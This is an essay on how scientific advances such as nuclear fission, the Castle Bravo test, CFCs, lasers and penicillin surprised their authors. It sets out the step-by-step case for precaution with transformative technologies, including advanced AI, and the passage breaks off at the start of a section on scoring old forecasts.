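# Unforeseen Results of Scientific Advances and the Case for Caution with Powerful Technologies

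## The argument from surprise to caution, step by step

Scientific discoveries and new technologies sometimes have unexpected effects. Marie Curie's research on radioactivity opened the way to both nuclear medicine and nuclear waste. Chemists thought chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were safe refrigerants, then learned decades later that the gases destroy ozone in the upper atmosphere. Some people conclude from such cases that societies should develop powerful new technologies more slowly, or hold them back until researchers understand them better. The best-known form of that conclusion is the precautionary principle, a family of rules about what to do when a serious harm is possible but unproven. The argument from surprise to caution has several steps, and a person can accept some of them and reject others.

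### Scientific revolutions and their authors

The most famous account of large scientific advances comes from *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) by Thomas Kuhn, a historian and philosopher of science. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Revolutions* (2009), Kuhn held that researchers in a mature science work most of the time under a "paradigm", a set of model problems and solutions from which they learn what good research looks like. Their detailed work eventually produces results that do not fit the paradigm. If the field's best researchers fail for long enough to explain those results, their colleagues lose confidence in the paradigm, and a rival may win over the leading researchers. Kuhn called this change of paradigm a revolution. He thought a revolution need not involve many new findings. Relativity, for example, mostly reorganised familiar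 material on his account.

Almost nobody who studies science now accepts Kuhn's model in every detail, and historians disagree about which episodes count as scientific revolutions. The historian I. B. Cohen proposed demanding tests: the scientists involved must see themselves as revolutionaries, and both their contemporaries and later generations must agree. Copernicus fails because few people paid attention to his work for half a century. Max Planck is a harder case. In 1900 he derived a law for the radiation that hot bodies give off, and over the next twenty-five years he and (mainly) others made that derivation a central part of quantum theory. Yet Kuhn himself later found it surprisingly difficult to show that Planck was a revolutionary in 1900, or thought he was. Many philosophers therefore think that later generations decide whether work was revolutionary, based on its consequences.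 If they are right, work that ends up overturning a field can look ordinary to the person doing it.

"Revolution" also has a looser sense that includes new instruments and techniques. The physicist Freeman Dyson argued for this sense, associating the first half of the twentieth century with Kuhn's idea-driven revolutions and the second half, broadly, with the tool-driven kind that the historian Peter Galison described (Dyson, 2012). A chemist writing in Scientific American's *Chemistry and Biology* agreed almost completely, because chemistry grew out of the experimental craft of alchemy.

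The case for caution needs this looser sense of "advance" because a theory alone does no harm. An advance, then, is a new theory, technique or technology, and its authors are the scientists and engineers who made it, not outsiders who commented on it. The case for caution mainly concerns transformative technologies, meaning those able to change the economy, security or survival of whole societies. Authorship can be unclear. Quantum theory had dozens of authors over a quarter of a century, so what "its authors expected" depends on which author and which year.

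### What an author can be wrong about

Authors can misjudge four different things about their own work:

- Whether or when something is possible. Experts long believed that there was no practical way to release the energy in atoms, as Science News recounts, and they were wrong.
- How large an effect it will have. Planck's derivation of 1900 is the example.
- What side effects it has. CFCs damaged the ozone layer while everyone thought them harmless.
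- How people will use it. John von Neumann wanted programmable computers for weather forecasting, and Neuenschwander (2020), in *Discoveries, Unintended Consequences, and the Values of Science*, doubts that he intended the facial recognition with which a dictatorship can intimidate its people.

An unforeseen result here is an effect, harmful or beneficial, that the people who made an advance did not expect at the time. The von Neumann example concerns what he intended, which is a different matter. A drug company that lists side effects in the packet intends none of them but expects them all. Much of Neuenschwander's list also concerns intentions. The founders of the internet surely did not mean to end deep reading, but some of them may have seen it coming.

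The classic paper on why people fail to foresee the results of their own actions is "The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action", which the American sociologist Robert K. Merton published in 1936. Merton was writing about deliberate social action in general, and inventions were not his main concern. One of the five causes he listed is ignorance. People act before they know enough, sometimes because they have to act quickly and sometimes because finding out would take time and energy that they want for other things. Another cause is error, especially the assumption that what worked last time will work again. A third is what Merton called the "imperious immediacy of interest", when people want an immediate result so badly that they do not look past it.

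Basic values can have the same effect when people feel bound to act regardless of the consequences. Merton's example was Max Weber's account of the Protestant ethic, in which believers worked hard and spent little out of religious duty, and the wealth they built up then weakened their asceticism. Merton's remaining cause is the self-defeating prediction, a public forecast that becomes false because people hear it and change what they do. Marx predicted that workers would sink ever deeper into misery, and Merton suggested that Marx's own teaching slowed this process by helping workers to organise.

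Merton also warned against equating unanticipated results with bad ones, and against trusting what people later say about their purposes, since they tend to adjust the story to fit the outcome. The second warning applies equally to scientists' memoirs.

### Risk, uncertainty and ignorance

Decision theorists separate different ways of not knowing what will happen. The best-known distinction is the economist Frank Knight's, from 1921, between risk, which people can measure, and uncertainty, which they can only estimate subjectively (as summarised in *Toward a Commonly Shared Public Policy Perspective for Analyzing Risk Coping Strategies*). Writers on precaution usually add ignorance as a further category, and the definitions in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* are typical.

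Suppose a player must draw one marble from a bag and pay £100 if it is black. If she knows that the bag holds 90 white marbles and 10 black ones, she faces risk, because she knows the possible outcomes and their probabilities. She can work out that a draw costs her £10 on average. If she knows only that every marble is white or black, she faces uncertainty, because she knows the possible outcomes but has no reliable probabilities for them. If nobody has ever looked inside and the bag may hold things other than marbles, she faces ignorance, because she cannot even list the possible outcomes.

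A substance can move from one category to another as people learn about it. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, a set of case studies of hazards from 1896 to 2000, puts the link between asbestos and mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs, under ignorance before 1959. It puts the diseases asbestos causes under risk from 1965, because researchers knew their probabilities. Antibiotics in animal feed have been under uncertainty since 1969, because scientists knew that resistance in humans was possible but not how probable it was. CFCs were under ignorance until 1974.

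Not everyone thinks the line between risk and uncertainty matters. The philosopher Dominic Roser, whose paper is summarized in the *Introduction to the Special Issue on Climate Ethics*, argues that policymakers almost always have some subjective probability. He says they should use even a shaky figure if it is the best available, though he still thinks they should follow precautionary intuitions. His point is harder to extend to ignorance, because the player with the unopened bag could put 5% on "something that is not a marble" but could not say how bad drawing it would be for her.

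Most unforeseen results come from ignorance, though people can also be surprised by an outcome they considered and dismissed as very unlikely. The European Environment Agency adds that ignorance is the source of scientific discoveries as well as of ozone holes and rare cancers. A society that refused to act under ignorance would avoid such harms but would also miss the discoveries.

### The argument

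Laid out in steps, the argument runs:

1. Major advances often have results that their authors did not expect.
2. Some of those results could be severe and irreversible.
3. Where a result could be severe and irreversible, the lack of proof that it will happen does not license developers to go on unchecked.
4. Slowing the work would reduce the danger at an acceptable cost.
5. So developers should slow the work.

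"The work" can refer to many things, such as a class of chemicals or a line of virus experiments. For people who call for slower development of advanced AI, it usually means the attempt to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches people at nearly all intellectual work, or superintelligence, which is AI that would far exceed them. Applying the argument to a particular technology requires an assumption that is not on the list, that the technology is similar enough to those in the historical record to be prone to surprises as they were. "Slowing" can mean a moratorium, which is a stop until some condition is met, a pause, which is a stop for a set time, or a slowdown, in which work continues at a reduced pace. The drawbacks of these differ a good deal.

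Someone who already foresees a particular disaster does not need step 1 and can argue for caution from that forecast. The appeal to surprise is for cases where nobody can yet describe the harm, or where the experts' reassurances are in doubt.

The claim that scientific advances often surprise the people who make them is a historical one. Testing it fairly would require a sample of advances, chosen without regard to how they turned out, and a comparison of the results with what those people wrote at the time. A list of famous surprises is not enough, because people remember surprises. Successful predictions are also easy to find. Science News credits James Clerk Maxwell with foreseeing radio waves a couple of decades before their discovery, and Francis Crick with getting basically right how proteins are made from genes. To support the case for caution, the surprises also have to involve danger.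 In 1998 astronomers found that the expansion of the universe was speeding up, when nearly everyone expected it to be slowing down, but the discovery endangered nobody.

Surprises are harder to count when outsiders foresaw the harm. In many of the European Environment Agency's cases, the authorities ignored an early warning, or even a "loud and late" one. The harm may still have surprised the people who developed the technology, but the natural remedy in such cases is to listen to warnings rather than to slow research because nobody can tell where it leads.

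Past cases can also help show whether some surprises could be severe and irreversible, through the size of the damage and the length of the recovery. Irreversible harm is harm that is impossible or impractical to undo. An existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's future potential, has no precedent, but anyone in a position to check would find none, however large the danger had been. Support for that possibility has to come from a mechanism, meaning a physical, biological or strategic account of how the harm would come about. Weaker clues can sometimes stand in for a mechanism. The European Environment Agency suggests treating a chemical's persistence, and its tendency to build up in living things, as predictors of harm before anybody knows which harm. An opponent would try to show that the mechanism fails, or that people have usually managed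 to contain surprises.

Step 3 is a rule about conduct, so no experiment can decide it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy groups the defences of it under three motives: authorities ignored warnings in the past, with harmful results; there are moral duties towards human health, the environment and future generations; and rational choice theory, which works well for risk, gives no agreed answer under uncertainty or ignorance. People also disagree about how strong the rule should be. According to *Why has Not There Been More Research of Concern?*, most versions of precaution share the idea that definitive evidence of harm is not needed to justify deliberation or action. This idea is compatible with both the mild wording of the 1992 Rio Declaration and the stricter Wingspread statement of 1998. *The Idea of Precaution* discusses a far more demanding thesis, that there is a duty to prevent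 or limit possible damage even when all anyone knows about its probability is that it is greater than zero.

The question between these is how much evidence should be enough. The European Environment Agency describes a range of standards, from "reasonable grounds for concern" to the criminal courts' "beyond reasonable doubt", and notes that the choice among them shifts the consequences of being wrong from some people to others. A critic of step 3 would look for clear cases in which following the rule would be a mistake, or in which it forbids both acting and not acting.

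Step 4 requires the most evidence. It needs cases in which some government or firm held back while others went ahead, a record of what anyone learned in the meantime, and a count of false positives, which are precautions against dangers that turned out not to exist. The benefits and drawbacks of caution are both hard to measure. The burdens of preventive action are usually tangible and immediate and fall on identifiable people, whereas the harms of inaction are diffuse and come later, so a quick tally will tend to favour inaction. The European Environment Agency also acknowledges that over-precaution has a substantial downside, because it prevents innovations and lines of inquiry. False positives are hard to count because, as with Merton's self-defeating prediction, a precaution that works can leave the same record as a precaution against nothing.

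His other causes bear on whether delay would help at all. More time helps with haste, but it helps with ignorance only if somebody uses it to find things out, and perhaps only if the facts can be found without going ahead. It does little about people who feel bound by their values to proceed. Planck's case also suggests that delay would be hard to target. If the work that transforms a field can look ordinary at the start, a regulator in 1900 would have had no reason to pick out Planck's paper and could have caught it only by slowing a great deal of harmless physics.

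Even if all four premises hold, they leave open who should slow the work. Jacob Bronowski, a mathematician who had helped survey the bomb damage at Nagasaki, was sure that it should not be the discoverer. In a passage that Neuenschwander quotes with approval, Bronowski called a scientist who withheld the discovery of atomic energy's destructive effects "a maniac", because he thought that society must decide what a nation does with what it knows and that scientists have no special competence to do so. His objection applies to scientists who censor themselves in secret. It still allows a public decision to slow the work, and even requires that the public know enough to make one.

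## Discoveries whose results their authors did not expect

The argument for caution starts from the claim that major advances often surprise the people who make them. Nuclear fission is a good first case because people argued in print about atomic energy for forty years before anyone released it in large amounts. *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986) collects what scientists and newspapers wrote on the subject from the discovery of radioactivity in 1896 to the end of 1939, so readers can compare the expectations with the outcome.

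### Fission, 1933 to 1942

On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus and ran the Cavendish Laboratory in Cambridge, told a meeting of the British Association for the Advancement of Science that people who looked to the atom for power were talking "moonshine". He had in mind a 1932 experiment in which his colleagues John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton split lithium nuclei by firing protons at them. Each split released about 17 million electron volts, compared with a few electron volts for a vigorous chemical reaction. But only about one proton in a hundred million hit its target, so the machine used far more energy than the reactions released.

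Newspapers printed different versions of the remark. In the American wording that Badash and colleagues quote, Rutherford said that it was moonshine to expect atomic energy "with the means at present at our disposal and with our present knowledge". The versions in The Times and Nature, both reproduced in Backreaction's *Advent calendar #23* (2011), don't mention present knowledge. *Splitting the Atom* (1933), a cable in New Zealand's Ashburton Guardian, said the experiments proved the hopes to be moonshine. With the qualifying words, the remark was correct. But A. S. Eve's 1939 biography of Rutherford quotes a stronger statement, a forecast that proved wrong, that physicists could not control atomic energy for any commercial purpose and were not likely ever to do so.

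The historian John Jenkin has argued that Rutherford foresaw atomic weapons and deliberately played down the idea to delay a terrible war. The evidence is mixed, and the question looks unanswerable. Around 1930 Rutherford sought out the secretary of the Committee of Imperial Defence to tell him that nuclear transformations might one day matter to the country's defence. In a lecture of January 1936 he said that slow neutrons opened up new possibilities if anyone could find a way to produce them in quantity with little energy. But in a private letter of 1922, he assured a friend that if atomic disintegration were feasible, it would have happened long ago on this ancient planet. He had no public to mislead in that letter, although he wrote it ten years before the discovery of the neutron.

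Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had left Berlin soon after Hitler came to power, read about the speech in a London newspaper. Szilard (1968) recalls in *Reminiscences*, a memoir transcribed from tapes, that he was thinking about the speech when he stopped for a red light at Southampton Row. As he crossed the road, he saw a way round Rutherford's difficulty. Neutrons have no electric charge, so a nucleus does not repel them as it repels protons. If some element gave off two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, a large enough lump of it would sustain a chain reaction, in which one split caused two more, and those two caused four.

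This story depends on Szilard's memory, and Badash and colleagues order the events differently. In their account, Szilard first took Rutherford a scheme that used protons and alpha particles, Rutherford threw him out of the office (or so Szilard told his friend Edward Teller), and the idea about neutrons came afterwards. The documentary evidence is firmer from the spring of 1934, when Szilard applied for a British patent on a neutron chain reaction. His application described the idea of a critical size and named uranium and thorium as elements that could release energy.

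Szilard then spent years on the wrong elements. He suspected beryllium, because a published figure for the mass of helium was wrong and made beryllium appear unstable. He asked the chemist and Zionist leader Chaim Weizmann for £2,000 to pay for tests of all ninety-two elements, but Weizmann could not raise the money. Indium failed too. On 21 December 1938 he wrote to the British Admiralty, which held the patent in secret, to withdraw it because he could not make the process work.

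That same month, in Berlin, the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann were studying what happens when neutrons strike uranium. The physicist Enrico Fermi had done the experiment in Rome in 1934 and found several new radioactive substances. Most people took these for elements heavier than uranium, because a nucleus that captures a neutron and then emits an electron moves up one place in the periodic table. Some of the substances behaved like radium. To extract a trace of radium, a chemist adds barium, which is chemically similar and carries the radium out of solution, and then separates the two by repeated crystallisation. Hahn had worked with radioactive elements since 1904, but this time he and Strassmann could not separate the radioactive substance from the barium. They had to conclude that their "radium" was barium, an element little more than half as heavy as uranium. They called this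 "a drastic step which goes against all previous experience in nuclear physics" and said that a series of coincidences might have misled them.

Lise Meitner, who had worked with Hahn until she fled Germany, explained the result over Christmas with her nephew, the physicist Otto Frisch. They pictured the uranium nucleus as a drop of liquid. An extra neutron makes the drop wobble until it stretches, and then the electric repulsion between its two ends tears it apart. They estimated that each split releases about 200 million electron volts.

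Physicists had missed fission for four years. Meitner and Frisch (1939) explained in *Disintegration of Uranium by Neutrons* that chemists had always assumed the products of bombarding uranium with neutrons lay close to uranium in the periodic table, because the only particles anyone had seen leave a nucleus carried one or two units of charge. Badash and colleagues add that all the hopeful claims about atomic energy had concerned improvements to known reactions, and that nobody anticipated a new kind. One exception was the German chemist Ida Noddack, who suggested in 1934 that Fermi might have broken uranium into large pieces. Science News' *Here are the Top 10 times scientific imagination failed* includes the neglect of her idea. When Frisch told the Danish physicist Niels Bohr about fission, Bohr struck his forehead and said "Oh, what fools we have been!"

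After that, physicists quickly saw the consequences. On 25 January 1939 John Dunning of Columbia University, who had just detected the energy of fission himself, wrote "Here is real atomic energy!" in his notebook. The next day he noted that the process might sustain itself if it released more neutrons. In Berkeley, Robert Oppenheimer "proved" that fission was impossible, but a few hours later he saw the evidence on an oscilloscope, and soon he was talking about bombs. *Nuclear Fission*, a 1940 review article, opens by saying that it normally takes ten years, perhaps fifty, to tell which development in physics was the most important of its year, but that many people had felt sure about 1939 within the first few weeks.

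Fermi was more doubtful. By early 1939 he and Szilard were both in New York, and Szilard wanted physicists to keep quiet about chain reactions so that Germany would not learn of them. He asked Isidor Rabi, a physicist at Columbia, to raise this with Fermi, who answered "Nuts!" When Szilard and Rabi went to ask him why, Fermi said there was a "remote possibility" that fission released neutrons and so made a chain reaction possible. Rabi asked what he meant by remote, and Fermi said ten per cent. Rabi replied that ten per cent was not remote "if it means that we may die of it". This account comes from Szilard's memoir, so the wording is his recollection.

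People still use the story in debates about AI. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, a page on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book about the danger of superintelligence, moves straight from the street crossing to Fermi's "Nuts!", as though Fermi had been judging Szilard's idea as it stood in 1933. The two scenes are more than five years apart, and fission was discovered between them. Fermi was guessing at something nobody had yet measured, a few weeks after news of fission broke. The page also describes Fermi as losing the argument over publication, but by Szilard's own account the head of the physics department eventually decided that the group should publish. The page's larger lesson, that an expert's first intuition about a drastic change can be poor, still holds.

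A single occurrence does not show that the ten per cent estimate was bad, because events rated at ten per cent should happen one time in ten. A better criticism is that Szilard had a physical reason for a higher figure. Heavy nuclei contain more neutrons for each proton than medium-weight ones do, so when uranium splits, the fragments have excess neutrons. On 3 March 1939 he and Walter Zinn looked for these neutrons at Columbia and found them in one afternoon.

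A bomb still looked far off. In April Bohr argued that it would take the entire efforts of a country to separate enough uranium-235, the rare form that slow neutrons split. In May 1940 Scientific American published J. Harrington's *Don't Worry—It Can't Happen*, about a French experiment in which the chain reaction had died out. The French team warned that the reaction might die out only in their own set-up, a large mass of uranium under water, but Harrington wrote that most scientists thought it very likely would do so in general. That spring in Birmingham, Frisch and Rudolf Peierls calculated that a bomb would need only a few kilograms of uranium-235, whereas earlier estimates had run to tons.

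Fermi's team started the first reactor at the University of Chicago on 2 December 1942. It was a pile of uranium and graphite, in which the graphite slowed the neutrons. In a recollection published by the American Institute of Physics, Szilard says that he shook Fermi's hand afterwards and told him the day would go down as a black one in the history of mankind.

### The people who saw it coming

Szilard credited his alarm to a novel, H. G. Wells's *The World Set Free* (1914), in which atomic bombs destroy the world's major cities in a war set in 1956. Wells took his physics from Frederick Soddy, the chemist who had worked out with Rutherford how one radioactive element turns into another. In 1903 Soddy described the earth as "a storehouse stuffed with explosives" that might need only a suitable detonator. In 1915 he told an audience that someone might learn to release the energy of a pound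 of matter instantly, with the force of 150 tons of dynamite, and that people must therefore learn to live without war.

Some scientists did anticipate the consequences of research on radioactivity. Frederick Soddy, who helped found the field, expected atomic weapons thirty years early. In his 1905 Nobel lecture, Pierre Curie warned that radium could become very dangerous in criminal hands, though he still thought that new discoveries would bring more good than harm. The Russian mineralogist Vladimir Vernadsky wrote in 1922 that people would inevitably learn to control atomic energy and might destroy themselves with it. When asked about nuclear energy in 1934, the Soviet physicist Lev Landau replied that someone only had to find a reaction that was started by neutrons and released more of them.

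None of them knew the mechanism. Before 1939 nobody combined Noddack's idea of a nucleus breaking apart with Szilard's idea of a chain reaction, and without both, nobody could say how Soddy's detonator would work. In the late 1920s Robert Millikan, the head of Caltech, attacked Soddy for raising a "hobgoblin". He thought the data supported him, because measurements of atomic masses showed that only the heaviest elements would release energy by breaking up, and these made up less than one per cent of all matter. He ignored fusion, and he failed to consider that one per cent of the earth's accessible crust is a great deal of material.

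People who made forecasts about atomic energy also made mistakes, which tend to be forgotten. Soddy imagined a detonator that would return the whole earth to chaos. In 1900 an American chemist wondered whether bicycles would soon carry lamps lit by radium. The biochemist J. B. S. Haldane expected people to release atomic energy, but only after they had travelled to the moon. In May 1939 a science writer on the New York Times told readers that a tiny amount of uranium-235 would blow a hole a hundred miles wide. A list of forecasts drawn up in 1939 would have included the right one, but nothing would have distinguished it from the many others.

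### Castle Bravo and the burning atmosphere

A device can be dangerous because it is more powerful than expected, even when everyone knows what it is for. Scientists at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, ran a betting pool on the power of the Trinity test of July 1945. According to Douglas, in *The Bitter Aftertaste of “Technical Sweetness”*, Oppenheimer chose the equivalent of 300 tons of TNT and most of the others chose far less than 10,000. The explosion was equivalent to nearly 20,000 tons.

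The Castle Bravo test, which the United States carried out at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific on 1 March 1954, involved a more serious error. The device was a hydrogen bomb, in which a fission explosion heats and compresses a second stage so that light nuclei fuse. Its fuel was solid lithium deuteride, a compound of lithium and deuterium, or heavy hydrogen. About 40 per cent of the lithium was lithium-6, the rarer of lithium's two natural forms. A neutron striking lithium-6 produces helium and tritium, a still heavier form of hydrogen. The tritium fuses with the deuterium and releases a fast neutron, which can strike more lithium.

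The designers treated the other 60 per cent of the lithium, lithium-7, as inert. They expected a lithium-7 nucleus that caught a neutron to become lithium-8, which takes most of a second to decay, long after a bomb has finished exploding. But a sufficiently fast neutron breaks lithium-7 into helium and tritium, and a neutron comes out free to react again. Harold Agnew, a physicist who later directed Los Alamos, recalled that the people who measured lithium's reactions had missed this one. The lithium-7 therefore supplied extra tritium without using up neutrons. This led to more fusion, which released fast neutrons that split more of the uranium around the fuel.

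In March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, that its designers had predicted would yield about 6 megatons, equivalent to 6 million tons of TNT. It yielded about 15. Radioactive ash fell on the inhabited atolls of Rongelap and Utirik and on a Japanese fishing boat, the Lucky Dragon, whose radio operator died that September. The yield was unexpected, but weather reports before the test had already shown some of the wind blowing towards Rongelap.

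In 1942 Edward Teller worried that a fission bomb might heat the air enough for its nitrogen nuclei to fuse, and that the energy released might spread the reaction until the whole atmosphere burned. Oppenheimer took this seriously enough to travel to Michigan to consult Arthur Compton, who was in charge of the chain-reaction work. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, found unjustified assumptions in Teller's calculation. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* quotes Bethe saying in 1982 that he had not believed it "from the first minute".

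Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin wrote up the full argument in 1946 as *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*. Hot air gains energy from fusing nuclei and loses it as radiation, mainly from its electrons. A fire can spread only if the gains exceed the losses at some temperature. The three physicists deliberately exaggerated how readily nitrogen would react, and the losses still exceeded the gains at every temperature. One "disquieting feature" was that the ratio of losses to gains fell as the temperature rose, to a minimum of about 1.6. According to Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, only bombs far larger than any then under consideration could reach such temperatures, and a further process would drain energy even then. The three physicists nonetheless recommended more work on the subject, because the argument was complicated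 and had little experimental support.

Bethe wrote in 1976 that ignition had never been a matter of probabilities, because it was simply impossible. He was rejecting the figure in a popular story, which says that the scientists put the odds of destroying the world at just under three in a million and went ahead. The story comes from an article that the novelist Pearl Buck published in 1959 after talking to Compton. Fermi also offered at Trinity to take bets on whether the bomb would destroy only New Mexico or the whole world, but he was joking, according to Restricted Data, a blog on the history of nuclear secrecy. Some worry remained, however. When the flash lasted longer than James Conant, one of the officials in charge of the bomb project, expected, he thought for a moment that the atmosphere had caught fire.

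Both problems belonged to the same field and many of the same people worked on them, but the Bravo calculation failed badly. Bravo's designers wanted a best estimate, which depended on listing all the important reactions. The ignition report instead set an upper limit that allowed for nitrogen being more reactive than anyone believed, so it was much better protected against error. However, its margin of 1.6 protects only against errors smaller than that factor, and the reaction omitted from the Bravo calculation made the yield two and a half times the estimate.

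### Chlorofluorocarbons

Some people foresaw the dangers of fission, but for decades no one foresaw those of CFCs. Refrigerators in the 1920s used ammonia, sulphur dioxide or methyl chloride, and leaks of these gases poisoned people in their homes. In 1928 General Motors, which owned Frigidaire, asked its chemist Thomas Midgley to find a gas that was neither flammable nor toxic. Midgley noticed that the elements that form gases are towards the right of the periodic table, that compounds of elements on that side are less flammable, and that lighter elements are generally less toxic. This led him to fluorine. He and his colleagues soon made dichlorodifluoromethane, which was sold as Freon. At a chemists' meeting in 1930, he inhaled the gas and blew out a candle with it to show that it was neither toxic nor flammable.

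Midgley had tested for the known dangers, and in those respects the gas was as safe as he claimed. With his earlier invention, leaded petrol, doctors already knew that lead was poisonous, and some objected at the time. CFCs are useful because they react with almost nothing, but this also means that nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks them down. In 1928 nobody could have known the consequences. In 1930 Sydney Chapman published the first theory of how sunlight makes and destroys ozone, and it involved only oxygen.

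In the early 1970s, the British scientist James Lovelock found CFCs in the air over the Atlantic, using a detector he had invented that could pick up a few parts in a trillion. The amount was close to the total that industry had ever released. Lovelock and his co-authors wrote in 1973 that the gases posed no conceivable hazard.

Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, asked where the gas would finally go. Their answer, published in Nature in June 1974, was that CFC molecules drift up over decades into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light strong enough to break them knocks off a chlorine atom. The chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule (O₃), which leaves ordinary oxygen and chlorine monoxide:

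Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

The chlorine monoxide then meets a free oxygen atom and gives up its own:

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

Because the reaction leaves the chlorine atom unchanged, a single atom can destroy roughly a hundred thousand ozone molecules before another reaction removes it. Ozone absorbs ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer and damages crops, so small amounts of CFCs could do a great deal of harm.

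Molina and Rowland foresaw the mechanism but not its worst effect. Most models of the early 1980s predicted an ozone loss of a few per cent over many decades. In 1985 Joseph Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that the ozone over their station in spring had already fallen by about 40 per cent. Ice clouds in the polar stratosphere speed up the release of active chlorine, and the models had left out those reactions, an omission similar to the one at Bikini. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, at first to halve the production of the main CFCs and later to end it. The gases last so long that the scientists who assess the treaty expect Antarctic ozone to return to its 1980 level only around 2066.

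Of these cases, CFCs give the strongest reason to worry about what we don't know. Midgley did not fail through carelessness, and ten more years of toxicity tests would not have revealed the damage to the ozone layer.

### Planck's quantum, the laser and penicillin

Other surprises harmed nobody, or did a great deal of good. The usual example from pure theory is Max Planck's work of 1900. He wanted to derive a formula that matched the measured colours of hot bodies, so he treated the walls of a hot body as oscillators and counted the ways they could share energy. This gave the right formula only if he divided the energy into small portions, each equal to the oscillator's frequency multiplied by a constant, now called *h*. He spent years trying to fit the constant into the old physics, and in 1931 he told the American physicist Robert Wood that dividing the energy had been an act of desperation.

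That letter is the main support for the picture of Planck as a reluctant revolutionary, but he wrote it thirty-one years after the event. In *Black-Body Theory and the Quantum Discontinuity* (1978), Kuhn doubted that Planck was a revolutionary in 1900. He argued that Planck did not yet mean that an oscillator could hold only certain amounts of energy, and that Einstein and Paul Ehrenfest were the first to recognize this restriction, around 1906. If Kuhn was right, Planck was not reluctant in 1900, because he had not yet recognized the idea he is supposed to have resisted.

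In 1917 Einstein derived Planck's formula in a new way, which required that light could make an excited atom emit more light of exactly the same kind. Theodore Maiman used that effect to build the first laser in 1960, and his assistant joked that it was a solution looking for a problem. Charles Townes, who with Arthur Schawlow had worked out how to build a laser in 1958, later recalled that the patent lawyers at Bell Laboratories saw little point in patenting it because light had never mattered to communications. Lasers now carry most of the world's long-distance data through glass fibres. They also repair retinas, a use Townes said he had never thought of. Yet Gordon Gould, a graduate student who had the idea for the laser independently, wrote in his notebook in 1957 that such a beam could heat matter to enormous temperatures.

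Penicillin proved far more useful than Alexander Fleming first expected. In September 1928 he noticed that a mould had killed the bacteria around it on a dish in his London laboratory. In his 1929 paper he recommended the mould's juice mainly for growing one kind of bacterium free of others, though he also suggested that it might serve as an antiseptic. He could not purify it, and for ten years very few people tried. In May 1940 Howard Florey's group in Oxford gave eight mice a lethal infection and treated four of them with penicillin. Only those four survived. By the end of the war the drug was saving large numbers of soldiers. Fleming did foresee one harmful result, correctly warning in his 1945 Nobel lecture that patients who took too little penicillin would breed resistant bacteria.

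### What the cases can show

These cases show that discoveries have surprised even the leading people in a field, sometimes within a few years of their confident statements, and that the surprises have involved all four things an author can misjudge. The cases cannot show how often this happens because, as the last section noted, people remember surprises. Science News found it "not too challenging" to compile ten failures of scientific imagination, but such lists leave out the thousands of papers from 1938 that led to nothing notable.

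Fission is also unusual in a way that makes it a weaker model case. The discovery amazed physicists, but they recognised its most important results within weeks, more than six years before Hiroshima. A government that wanted to act on the danger in February 1939 had warning, but there was no agreement on how probable a bomb was, so it faced uncertainty rather than ignorance. CFCs fit the argument from surprise much better, because no one had any idea of the harm for forty-six years.

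Hindsight makes outcomes seem more predictable than they were. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of an obscure war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, told some of them how it had supposedly ended, and asked how likely the various endings had looked from the account alone. Those who had been told an ending rated it as much more likely than the others did, even when he asked them to answer as if they did not know it. Bohr's exclamation about fools is probably an example of this bias, because the clues looked obvious only once Meitner and Frisch had put them together. Hindsight also makes correct predictions look more impressive. Soddy's sentence about the storehouse of explosives stands out now because of Hiroshima, but in 1903 people were also saying a good deal of nonsense about radium.

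Memory also changes these stories. Szilard's red light, Fermi's ten per cent, Planck's desperation and Compton's three in a million all come from recollections recorded about twenty to thirty years after the events. Dunning's notebook, Szilard's patent application and his letter to the Admiralty when he gave up are less dramatic but better evidence of what people expected.

"No one foresaw it" often means that the most eminent expert did not. In the 1930s, Nobel laureates disagreed about whether atomic energy was coming. When American reporters asked scientists in September 1933, Rabi and two chemists agreed with Rutherford, while Ernest Lawrence in Berkeley said that getting energy out of the atom was purely a matter of marksmanship. Einstein called the effort fruitless the following year. In 1935 the French physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie used his Nobel speech to predict explosive nuclear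 chain reactions, and in 1936 Bohr said that the goal was becoming more remote the more physicists learned.

In a lecture in November 1936, Rutherford said he doubted that even the most imaginative scientist could, except in rare cases, foresee the ultimate effect of a discovery. He proposed that the government set up a "Prevision Committee" to watch for applications that might harm the public. He died in October 1937, fourteen months before Hahn and Strassmann found the barium that revealed nuclear fission.

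## How well experts predict new technologies, and the chance of a disastrous surprise

Several researchers have measured how often technological forecasts are right by collecting old forecasts and scoring every one, not just the famous mistakes. Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, scored predictions Americans made in those fifty years. Fewer than half had come true or were on the way to coming true. General technical expertise helped slightly at best, and expertise in the particular field did not help at all. Predictions that nothing would change did about as well as predictions of change. Predictions of a technology's effects did significantly worse than predictions of the technology itself, which is the most relevant result for the argument from surprise because that argument is about effects.

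### Scoring old forecasts

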